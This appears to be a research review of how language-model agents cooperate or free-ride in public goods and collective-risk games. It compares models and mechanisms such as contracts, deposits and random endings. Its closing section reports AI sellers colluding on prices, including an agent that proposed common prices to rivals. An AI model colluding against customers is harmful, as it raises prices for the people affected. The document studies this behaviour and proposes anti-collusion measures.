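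Qwen3-235B skipped in 47 of 50 games with scripted partners who had contributed 2 units in every round. This weakens one possible defence of skipping, that a player who expects the other five to skip should do the same because 2 units can't save the group. Between 41 and 100 percent of Qwen players skipped round ten, depending on the wording of the prompt.

GPT-5.6 Luna's choices depended much more on the size of the pool. It skipped the last payment in 2 percent of cases when the group needed it, and in 53 percent when payments of 2 from the other five players would be enough. Skipping in the second case is sensible for one player but works badly when all six are copies of the same model. In self-play, groups with exactly 108 units after nine rounds reached the target in 92 percent of games, while groups that were ahead, with 110 to 118 units, reached it in 27 percent.

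A group with 110 units can still succeed if one player skips. If each of the six skips with probability 0.53 and the others pay 2, the chance that at most one skips is about 8 percent. Self-play can therefore also make a model look worse than it would with partners who don't all reason the same way.

### One late defector

In self-play, almost every Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player contributed exactly 2 units in every round, and no group missed the target. When Huynh and colleagues gave one of the six seats to Qwen3-235B, the group met the target in only 11 of 30 games.

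One player defecting in the last round is enough to make the group miss its target. Five players who pay 2 units in each of ten rounds contribute 100, and a sixth who stops after nine rounds contributes 18, for a total of 118. With a 90 percent risk of losing whatever they have left, the five reliable players expect to keep 2 units each and the defector 2.2. If all six had paid in every round, each would have kept 20. The others can't make up the difference because all the players choose their last payments at the same time and no round follows.

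One additional payment of 2 units, by any of the five at any point in the game, would have been enough. It would leave that player with 18 units for certain. Models that paid a little too much in self-play had this protection without planning for it:

| Model | Six copies reached 120 | Five copies and one Qwen3-235B reached 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 |
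| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Claude's players contributed about 21 units each, slightly more than Gemini's. Five Claude players and one Qwen player would together contribute about 123 units. In self-play, the extra unit is a small waste, so a test that scored only efficiency would rank Gemini higher.

Grok's groups had a far larger margin, but it reduced their earnings and other models exploited it. In groups with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units instead of its usual 19 or so. At a risk of 90 percent, Luna earned an average of 30.6 units in these games, while each Grok player earned 5.8.

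Jung and colleagues made 40 percent of the agents persistent cooperators in some of their prisoner's dilemma societies. This improved outcomes for the remaining agents when they were reasoning models, but not when they were ordinary instruction-tuned models.

### Copying whoever earns more

Developers and users tend to keep agents that perform well and replace the rest. If they judge performance by comparing members of the same group, they will favour free-riders. In the collective-risk game, all six players face the same pool and the same lottery, so the difference between two players' expected payoffs depends only on what they paid:

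payoff of A − payoff of B = c × (payment of B − payment of A)

Here c is 1 if the group reached the target and 1 − p if it did not. A member who contributes less than the others earns more than they do, even if that shortfall made the group miss the target.

Huynh and colleagues calculated the effect of such comparisons with a standard model called Fermi imitation, using the average payoffs from their games. A population contains N agents, each using one of the five models, and plays in randomly drawn groups of six. At each step, a random agent compares its average payoff with that of another random agent and switches to the other's model with probability

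1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is how much more the other agent earns. The probability is 0.5 if they earn the same, 0.88 if the other earns 2 units more and 0.12 if it earns 2 units less. New models enter so rarely that each newcomer either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. The percentages after the model names below show how much of the time, in the long run, that model makes up the whole population.

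| Risk | Leading model, population of 6 | Groups reaching 120 | Leading model, population of 30 | Groups reaching 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen3-235B (89%) | 9% | Qwen3-235B (100%) | 0% |
| 50% | Qwen3-235B (66%) | 28% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) | 100% |
| 90% | Qwen3-235B (47%) | 47% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) | 100% |

Picking a model at random would succeed about 75 percent of the time, so selection within a single group made success much less likely.

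The payoffs at 90 percent risk show why population size matters. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, it averaged 9.52 units and they averaged 9.16. Each player in an all-Gemini group would have earned 20. In a population of six, the Qwen player is slightly ahead, so the others tend to copy it. In a population of 30, a Gemini agent shares a group with the Qwen player only 5 times in 29 and earns 20 the rest of the time, so it averages 18.1, far more than the Qwen player. Even in a population of seven, Gemini agents average 11.0, which is still more than the Qwen player earns.

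At 10 percent risk, Qwen wins in both populations because its small saving outweighs the expected loss from missing the target. This outcome is also poor, because Qwen's groups earn about 19.5 units per player and would earn 36 if nobody contributed anything.

The encouraging result for larger populations depends on the level of risk and on the five models, none of which is a complete free-rider. At 50 percent risk, a player who never pays would earn 20 units on average beside five players who each pay a fair share of 20. In a population of 30, the fair-share players would average 18.3, so free-riding would spread. At 90 percent risk, the free-rider would earn 4, and free-riding would not spread.

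The result also depends on the game having a target. In the standard public goods game, a free-rider earns 20 tokens more than a contributor in the same group. Random mixing in a very large population reduces that advantage to 12 tokens but does not remove it. If agents copied the best earners, contributions would therefore disappear in the standard game at any population size.

### Selection between groups

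Selection can favour contributors if whole groups compete. Take two groups playing one round of the standard game. The first has three contributors, who earn 24 tokens each, and one free-rider, who earns 44. The second has one contributor, who earns 8, and three free-riders, who earn 28 each. If all eight players reproduce in proportion to their earnings, contributors fall from 50 percent of the population to 38 percent. If the group with higher total earnings replaces the other, they rise to 75 percent.

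In *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), Luis Celiktemel and colleagues tested whether cooperation survives selection among language model agents whose prompts evolved. According to a summary by Huynh and colleagues, the prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection, while group selection kept them prosocial.

Group selection seems to need small groups to sustain cooperation. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated imitation among strategies from three models, some selfish and some aimed at the collective good. With 64 players in each game, selfish strategies took over and earnings collapsed in a public goods game, a common-pool game and a collective-risk game. With four players, group selection partly preserved cooperation in the first two games but not in the collective-risk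 game.

A likely reason is that large groups differ too little from one another for selection between groups to have much effect. If half of a population contributes, one in sixteen random groups of four consists entirely of contributors, while nearly every random group of 64 is close to half contributors. This doesn't contradict the result for Gemini, because Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept six players in each game, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the games.

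### Strategies that agents write and pass on

In an earlier experiment, individual selection sometimes increased cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a repeated donation game. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the top half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not reliably rise among Gemini 1.5 agents and fell among GPT-4o agents.

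Vallinder and Hughes point out that selection may not be the cause of the rise in cooperation. If Claude tends to make each new strategy slightly more generous than the last, cooperation will rise even if the survivors are no better than the rest. A control group with randomly chosen survivors would reveal this drift. The market study included a neutral condition for this reason.

Whether cooperation survives depends on the game as well as the model. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents on a network played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with prompts that evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, although its stability depended on the network and the prompt language (English, French or Hindi). GPT-4o's cooperation may have lasted here because partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can retaliate directly.

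Free-riding can also spread within a single game, without agents comparing payoffs. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a 7B Qwen 2.5 model play 20 rounds of several games. Agents always saw an anonymous summary of the previous round, and the experimenters varied how many other agents' past actions each could also see. In the public goods game, the group earned most when agents saw no individual actions. The agents tended to imitate what they saw, and this spread free-riding. In games where imitation helped the group, more information was usually helpful or harmless. These results come from one small model, so they are weak evidence about current models.

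### Telling a model that it faces itself

A selfish agent might still contribute if it knows its partner is a copy, because it could reason that both will make the same choice. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether contributions depend on how the partner is described. Two models played 20 rounds with m = 0.8, each receiving 10 points per round. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. The prompt described the partner either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the same model.

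Each prompt also told the model to put collective welfare first, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same instruction.

| Model | Collective, first wording | Selfish, first wording | Collective, second wording | Selfish, second wording |
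|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the first wording, selfish models gave two to three points more to a supposed copy, as the argument about identical choices predicts. But models with collective instructions gave less, which that argument doesn't predict.

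The effects mostly shrank with the second wording, and some reversed. Long and Teplica had also stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning, so any of these changes could be responsible. They had noticed that Claude sometimes treated the repeated rules as a hint, at one point referring to "the SEVENTH reminder". The partner's name can evidently affect play, but these results don't support a general rule that models favour their own copies.

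### What a test of robustness would need

A good test would start with self-play and then replace the copies one at a time, both with other models and with scripted partners. One script should contribute reliably until the last round and then stop, because this behavior made Gemini's groups fail. Another should stop one round earlier. In the collective-risk game, the pool would then hold 106 instead of 108 before round ten, and the group could still succeed if two of the other five players paid 4 and the other three paid 2. This would show whether a model responds to the shortfall by paying more or just repeats its usual payment. Agents trained against varied partners, like those of Weis and colleagues, might do better on this test.

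The test should include cases where contributing can't help anyone, such as when the risk is zero or the pool is already full. Prompts should state the goal, with wording that varies between prompts, and half should ask the model to maximize the group's payoff. Huynh and colleagues tested only a selfish goal, so they can't tell whether the models responded to having a clear goal or to being told to be selfish.

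Experiments need to vary group size and population size separately. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that collective behaviour changes nonlinearly with group size, so results from four agents may not predict how forty will behave. The selection experiment should include an agent that never contributes, even if no current model plays that way, and a control in which agents copy each other at random. Designers should also repeat it with any contracts or mediators they plan to use, because these change the payoffs that selection acts on.

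With only 30 games per combination, the estimates are imprecise. Gemini succeeded in 11 of 30 games, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 20 to 53 percent. That is clearly worse than its perfect record in self-play, but the range is too wide to rank Gemini against GPT-5.6 Luna, which succeeded in 9.

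## What the results imply for designing cooperative agents

In the collective-risk game, a single player who stopped contributing in the last round could ruin the outcome for five reliable ones. A designer who wants cooperation to last can change how the game ends, what a player loses by withholding contributions, the rules of each round, or the agents themselves. Changes to the game matter most in open systems, where other people supply some of the agents and the designer cannot influence their training.

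### Endings that agents can't foresee

The easiest change is to replace the fixed number of rounds with a continuation probability. In the standard game, this probability must be at least one half to sustain contributions, but a designer should set it well above that, because at exactly one half a selfish player gains nothing by contributing. At 0.9, a player who withholds gains 12 tokens and can expect to lose 108 over the following rounds.

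Pal and colleagues stopped GPT-5 from defecting in round ten just by changing "10 rounds" to "at least 10 rounds". The evidence from people is less uniform. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* compares Dal Bó's results with those of Normann and Wallace (2012), who found no significant difference between prisoner's dilemmas with known, unknown and random endings. It also cites a 2018 survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, who concluded that random endings generally increase cooperation, especially among experienced players.

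The remedy weakens if agents can guess when the game will end. A real system stops for reasons that agents may notice, such as a spent budget or a nearly full context window. Selfish agents who discover that exactly three rounds remain are in an ordinary three-round game, and they withhold their contributions in all three. They can still cooperate before they find out, so if they find out late, cooperation is lost only in the few rounds that remain.

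A maximum length that everyone knows from the start harms cooperation much more. With a continuation probability of 0.9 and a cap of 50 rounds, the chance of reaching round 50 is only about 0.6 percent, but backward induction from that round still removes cooperation from every earlier one. A vague suspicion that the current round is the last does little harm by comparison. If the game would otherwise continue with probability 0.9 and the others are still contributing, a selfish agent should withhold only when it is more than 90 percent sure that the current round is the last.

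Renewable terms are another way to make an agent's choice in round ten affect its later earnings. Suppose an agent with a clean record may get a second ten-round term, and an agent that doesn't get one earns 20 tokens a round elsewhere. A second cooperative term is worth 120 tokens more than the alternative, so even a 10 percent chance of renewal offsets the 12 tokens gained by withholding in round ten. This fails if everyone knows which term is last. It also fails if the next term has no bearing on the agent's choices, as with a policy whose training reward covers one term at a time. In that case, the designer would have to add up the reward across terms.

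With staggered membership, every agent can know its own last round. Duffy and Lafky (2025) used this design with people in *Birth, death and public good provision*, periodically replacing old members of a group with new ones. In the standard game, suppose each member serves 12 rounds and one member leaves every third round. A selfish member withholds in their own last round. If they contribute in the round before, they earn 32 tokens in that round and 44 in the last, for a total of 76. If they withhold a round early, they earn 44, but the others then stop contributing and they earn 20 in the last round, for a total of 64.

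Each member can therefore contribute in 11 rounds out of 12, even though everyone knows when each member will leave. This works only if the group itself has no known end and members accept that someone about to leave will withhold one contribution. Newcomers also need to see the group's record, or they can't tell whether contributing is still the norm.

### A deposit settled after the last round

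If a game must have a fixed last round, players can stake something that is settled only after it. Before round one, each of the four players gives 13 tokens to a third party. After round ten, the third party returns every deposit except that of the first player to withhold. If several players tie for first, they all lose their deposits.

In round ten, if nobody has lapsed, withholding gains a selfish player 12 tokens and costs 13, so the player does better by contributing, regardless of what the others do. In earlier rounds the player has more to lose by withholding. Once somebody has lapsed, the remaining deposits can no longer be lost, so the other players face the same incentives as in the plain game and withhold from then on.

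| First lapse in | Gain in that round | Deposit lost | Lost in later rounds | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 12 | 13 | 0 | −1 |
| Round 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 | −13 |
| Round 5 | 12 | 13 | 60 | −61 |
| Round 1 | 12 | 13 | 108 | −109 |

Backward induction now leads to full contribution, which is the only subgame-perfect outcome. With an indefinite horizon, by contrast, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

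The rule that only the first lapse costs a deposit is essential. If every player instead lost their own deposit at their own first lapse, a player could withhold in rounds nine and ten while the others kept contributing to protect their deposits. That player would earn 24 extra tokens and lose only the 13-token deposit. To rule out every plan of this kind, the deposit would have to be at least 120 tokens.

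A deposit may also work well for reinforcement learners, at least when contributions are all or nothing. Early in training, somebody nearly always withholds in round one, so players lose their deposits there and contributing first becomes the better choice in that round. Once the agents contribute in round one, the first lapse moves to round two, then to later rounds. Cooperation should therefore spread from the first round towards the last, the opposite direction to unravelling.

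The third party has to see every contribution, follow a published rule and gain nothing from a forfeit. A player about to lose 13 tokens would pay almost that much to avoid it, and GPT-5.6 Luna leaders did go easy on members who paid them. Software with a fixed rule is safer, but it can make mistakes. If it catches a real lapse with probability d and records a false one with probability f, the condition for round ten becomes

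(d − f) × deposit > 12

With d at 0.9 and f at 0.05, a deposit of 15 tokens is enough. But the formula understates the damage from false records, because a single false record releases all the other players from their deposits. A software error like the one Pechon-Elkins and Chun found, which replaced missing moves with a fixed move, could therefore end cooperation for the whole group.

In human experiments, Kurzban et al. (2001) found that letting players commit themselves can increase production of a public good. The main objection to a deposit is that many real contributions are hard to observe. A third party can count tokens, but it can't easily tell whether an agent reviewed a colleague's code carefully or only skimmed it.

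### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several rule changes in *CoopEval*, using the same models and games for each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and each was told to maximise its own points. The researchers tried every combination of models three times, which gave more than 50,000 decisions.

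The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game with all-or-nothing contributions and m = 0.5, the traveller's dilemma, and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price and the one with the lower price gets a bonus, so each has an incentive to slightly undercut the other until both reach the lowest price. In the trust game, one player chooses how much to invest with a partner, who multiplies the money by four and may keep all of it.

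The mechanisms worked as follows:

- With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners every round but saw each new partner's record. A richer version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, a player could let a mediator act for them according to a plan that everyone had read. In the standard game, the mediator could contribute for all four players if all four delegated, and otherwise contribute nothing for anyone.
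- With contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on their actions. In the standard game, every contributor could collect 5 tokens from each of the other three. Contributing would then bring in 15 tokens and cost 12.

The contract in this example makes contributing the best choice even in a single round. If everyone contributes, the payments cancel out and each player earns 32 tokens. A lone free-rider earns 44 tokens but pays 15 under the contract, which leaves 29. Deducting the same amount through peer punishment would cost the punishers 5 tokens, while contract payments only move tokens between players.

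Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, the richer form of reputation, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided the repeated versions have a high enough continuation probability. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium too. The theorem therefore doesn't predict which mechanism will work best, and the results differed widely. In the table, 0 percent is the payoff when everybody defects and 100 percent the payoff when everybody cooperates.

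| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods game | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 17% | – |
| Reputation, richer record | 23% | 10% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, including the two that ran without reasoning. With a mechanism in place, the models mostly cited their own payoff and equilibrium play in their written reasoning, so they seem to have cooperated because the rules made it worthwhile.

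Repetition was much less effective in the public goods game (33 percent) and the traveller's dilemma (36 percent) than in the prisoner's dilemma (77 percent) and the trust game (89 percent). In the first two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before anyone had given them a reason to. A random ending gives selfish agents a reason to keep cooperating, but it doesn't get them to start. Reputation was less effective than repetition, and a richer record weakened it slightly further. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the game was less likely to continue, which is the opposite of what the theory implies.

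To choose a mediator or contract, each model drafted a proposal and the group voted. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for a player as withholding, no matter what the others did. Mediators did less well, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them.

Contracts can also divide the gains very unequally. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everybody had withheld, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The margins of error are large, but a group's average can be high even when one member loses from the deal.

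The last column of the table shows the effect of evolutionary pressure. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of each model and let the shares of the better earners grow over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this selection removed the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that cooperated poorly, and cooperation became almost complete.

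This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild. The calculation compares average payoffs across many groups, so a free-rider that earns more than the rest of its group but lowers the group's payoffs doesn't spread. In the collective-risk game, comparisons within a single group favoured that kind of player. The population also contained only six existing models, none trained to exploit the mechanisms.

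Contracts and mediators need enforcement, which the software in these experiments provided perfectly. Both are most useful where a platform already controls the payments or carries out the actions.

### Paying for effort in sequence

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a public goods game for language models that work on a shared task one after another. Each model sees either the previous answer or all the previous answers, and the last answer counts as the group's. Agent i receives

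reward = −cost of own effort + (ρ/n) × final score − penalty if the final score misses the target + γ × own score × final score / target

Here n is the number of agents, ρ sets how much the group's result is worth, and γ sets the size of a bonus for the agent's own work. Liang and colleagues proved that if ρ, γ and the penalty are large enough, the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every agent makes an effort and the group reaches its target.

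The result depends mostly on the proof's conditions. One of them requires ρ/n to exceed the highest marginal cost of effort. For the last agent, whose own score is the final score, this amounts to raising m above 1, which removes the dilemma. The proof also assumes that a language model always returns some answer, so every agent contributes something. The design is a sensible way to reward a team when the designer sets the payoffs, but it doesn't solve a dilemma whose payoffs are already fixed.

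Moving in sequence isn't enough by itself to make agents contribute. In the standard game, a selfish last mover still keeps all 20 tokens, and the earlier players can expect this. Moving in sequence can even lower total contributions among people, as Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) found for one version of a two-person game in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*.

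Liang and colleagues trained three small models with their reward, the largest with 8 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 93 percent with the mechanism and 79 percent without it when each model saw only the previous answer. When each model saw all the earlier answers, the figures were 96 and 77 percent. Accuracy fell to between 61 and 72 percent when the smallest model went last. These are good results for teamwork, but they measure correct answers, not free-riding. Training could have improved the answers even if no model had been free-riding before.

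### A norm or a strategy

A designer who controls the agents can train them to value contributing for its own sake, or to contribute because others will respond. Both kinds of agent behave the same way in the middle of a game with reliable partners, but they behave differently in three situations that a deployed agent is likely to meet.

| Situation | Contributing as a norm | Reciprocity learned from incentives |
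|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Contributes | Withholds if it recognises the round |
| Persistent exploiter | Keeps losing unless the norm has conditions | Stops after a short loss |
| Further training on its own reward | Likely to disappear | Survives while partners still reward it |

The norm has the advantage in the last round. In Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, frontier Claude models always cooperated with an unconditional cooperator, whereas Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the final round. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, the method that rewards an agent for helping partners after a good game, may also have cooperated to the end, but it isn't clear that they knew which round was the last.

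The ranking reverses when a partner exploits the agent. Grok's unconditional payments left it with 5.8 units, while its partner earned 30.6. A conditional norm avoids most of this loss. An agent could contribute in round ten if the others have contributed so far, and stop once they haven't. If the others contribute nothing in the last round, it loses 12 tokens, less than 4 percent of the 320 it could earn in the game. An agent that contributes unconditionally beside three free-riders loses 12 tokens every round, or 120 in all.

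Norms are hardest to maintain under further training. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained were more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma at first, but became greedy when rewarded only for their own points. Reciprocity lasts longer because it earns reward, but training would also teach a reciprocating agent to defect in any last round it can identify.

One response is to make the group's interest part of the reward throughout training. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) did this with reinforcement learners that shared an apple tree. They scored recorded games by how well the group withstood and recovered from disruptions, then fitted a reward function that gave higher-scoring games a higher total reward. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their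 own harvest exhausted the tree less often.

A conditional norm trained into an agent may not last, because whoever trains the agent next can choose a different reward. Tewolde and colleagues similarly argue that prompts and fine-tuning help only if users and developers choose to apply them. A conditional norm is therefore a good choice for a designer's own agents, but a shared platform still needs rules that work for selfish agents.

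### What to test before deployment

Designers should test an agent with a known last round, a random ending and a random ending with a cap, and tell it each time which one applies. If it contributes the same amount in all three, it is contributing out of habit, which may be useful but could fail under further training. Designers should also vary the agent's partners, because a ranking from a single mix can be misleading. In CoopEval's public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B was the second-best earner in an even mix of models but the second-worst after selection had changed the mix.

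In some rounds, contributing should lower the group's earnings. If m falls to 0.2 in the standard game, four players who contribute everything earn 16 tokens each, instead of the 20 they would keep by contributing nothing. An agent whose goal is to raise the group's earnings should stop contributing in these rounds, and one that continues is not adjusting to whether its contributions help anyone.

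The agent should also see the same information in the test as it will in use, because a change in information can change the outcome. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), language models that set a price every period from a full history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high. Models that saw summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally chose a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other.

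### Cooperation against outsiders

Those high prices also result from cooperation. Sellers who avoid undercutting each other face a social dilemma, because each could gain by cutting its price, but all of them earn more, at their customers' expense, if nobody does. A mechanism that helps agents maintain a public good can therefore also help them run a cartel.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learners can learn to collude without instructions. The sellers were programs using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation and updates those estimates by trial and error. They couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market. They learned to charge well above the competitive price, though usually somewhat less than a monopolist would.

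Calvano and colleagues also checked how the sellers kept prices up, because high prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn. When one seller cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to the old price. A designer of cooperative agents would want this kind of reciprocity, but it is an exception to the tendency of independent learners to defect, and perhaps a fragile one. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions, and Bichler and colleagues found that PPO, another common learning method, moved towards competitive prices in the markets they studied.

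Language models can keep prices high without prior practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of models to maximise long-run profit, and prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The researchers then reset some games to an earlier point and replaced one model's notes with notes about avoiding a price war. Prices rose substantially, so concern about retaliation in the notes was part of the cause. A later version of the paper found that the main results also held for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

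In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market for 200 periods. The table shows how much of the possible gain from colluding the sellers captured when all four used the same model.

| Model | Share of the gain from monopoly pricing |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano didn't compete either, and its prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Only markets with four different models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to set the high price, while its partners charged slightly less and earned more.

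Some models also negotiate openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by the company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

One reply is that collusion breaks down easily in realistic markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The increase was 10 percent when one seller cared only about the short term, 7 percent when one had less data about its competitor, and 3 percent with five patient sellers. But three sellers raised prices by 36 percent, and pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Some models also colluded well in Lee's four-seller markets, so a regulator can't rely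 on the number or variety of sellers alone to prevent collusion.

A stronger reply is that designers can choose where to apply these mechanisms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as agents cooperating in an undesired manner, and adapts measures people already use against it. Many of these measures reverse the designs above. A market operator can hide rivals' prices, forbid side payments and reward the first seller to defect, much as antitrust authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member who confesses.

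Enforcement seems to matter more than instructions. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which external enforcement reduced collusion but a ban written into the prompt did not. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so prompts may help with some models.

When an agent brings a cooperative norm into a market, the norm has to include everyone affected, because changing the market doesn't help with such an agent. In Lee's market, moving from competitive to monopoly prices raises the four sellers' combined profit by about 0.48 per period and lowers the standard measure of consumer benefit for this kind of demand by about 0.66. An agent that valued only its fellow sellers' earnings would keep the price high, while one that gave customers equal weight would lower it. But an agent often can't see who the customers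 are or what they lose. Lee's prompt, for example, gave the sellers their own sales and profits but no information about how much buyers valued the product.
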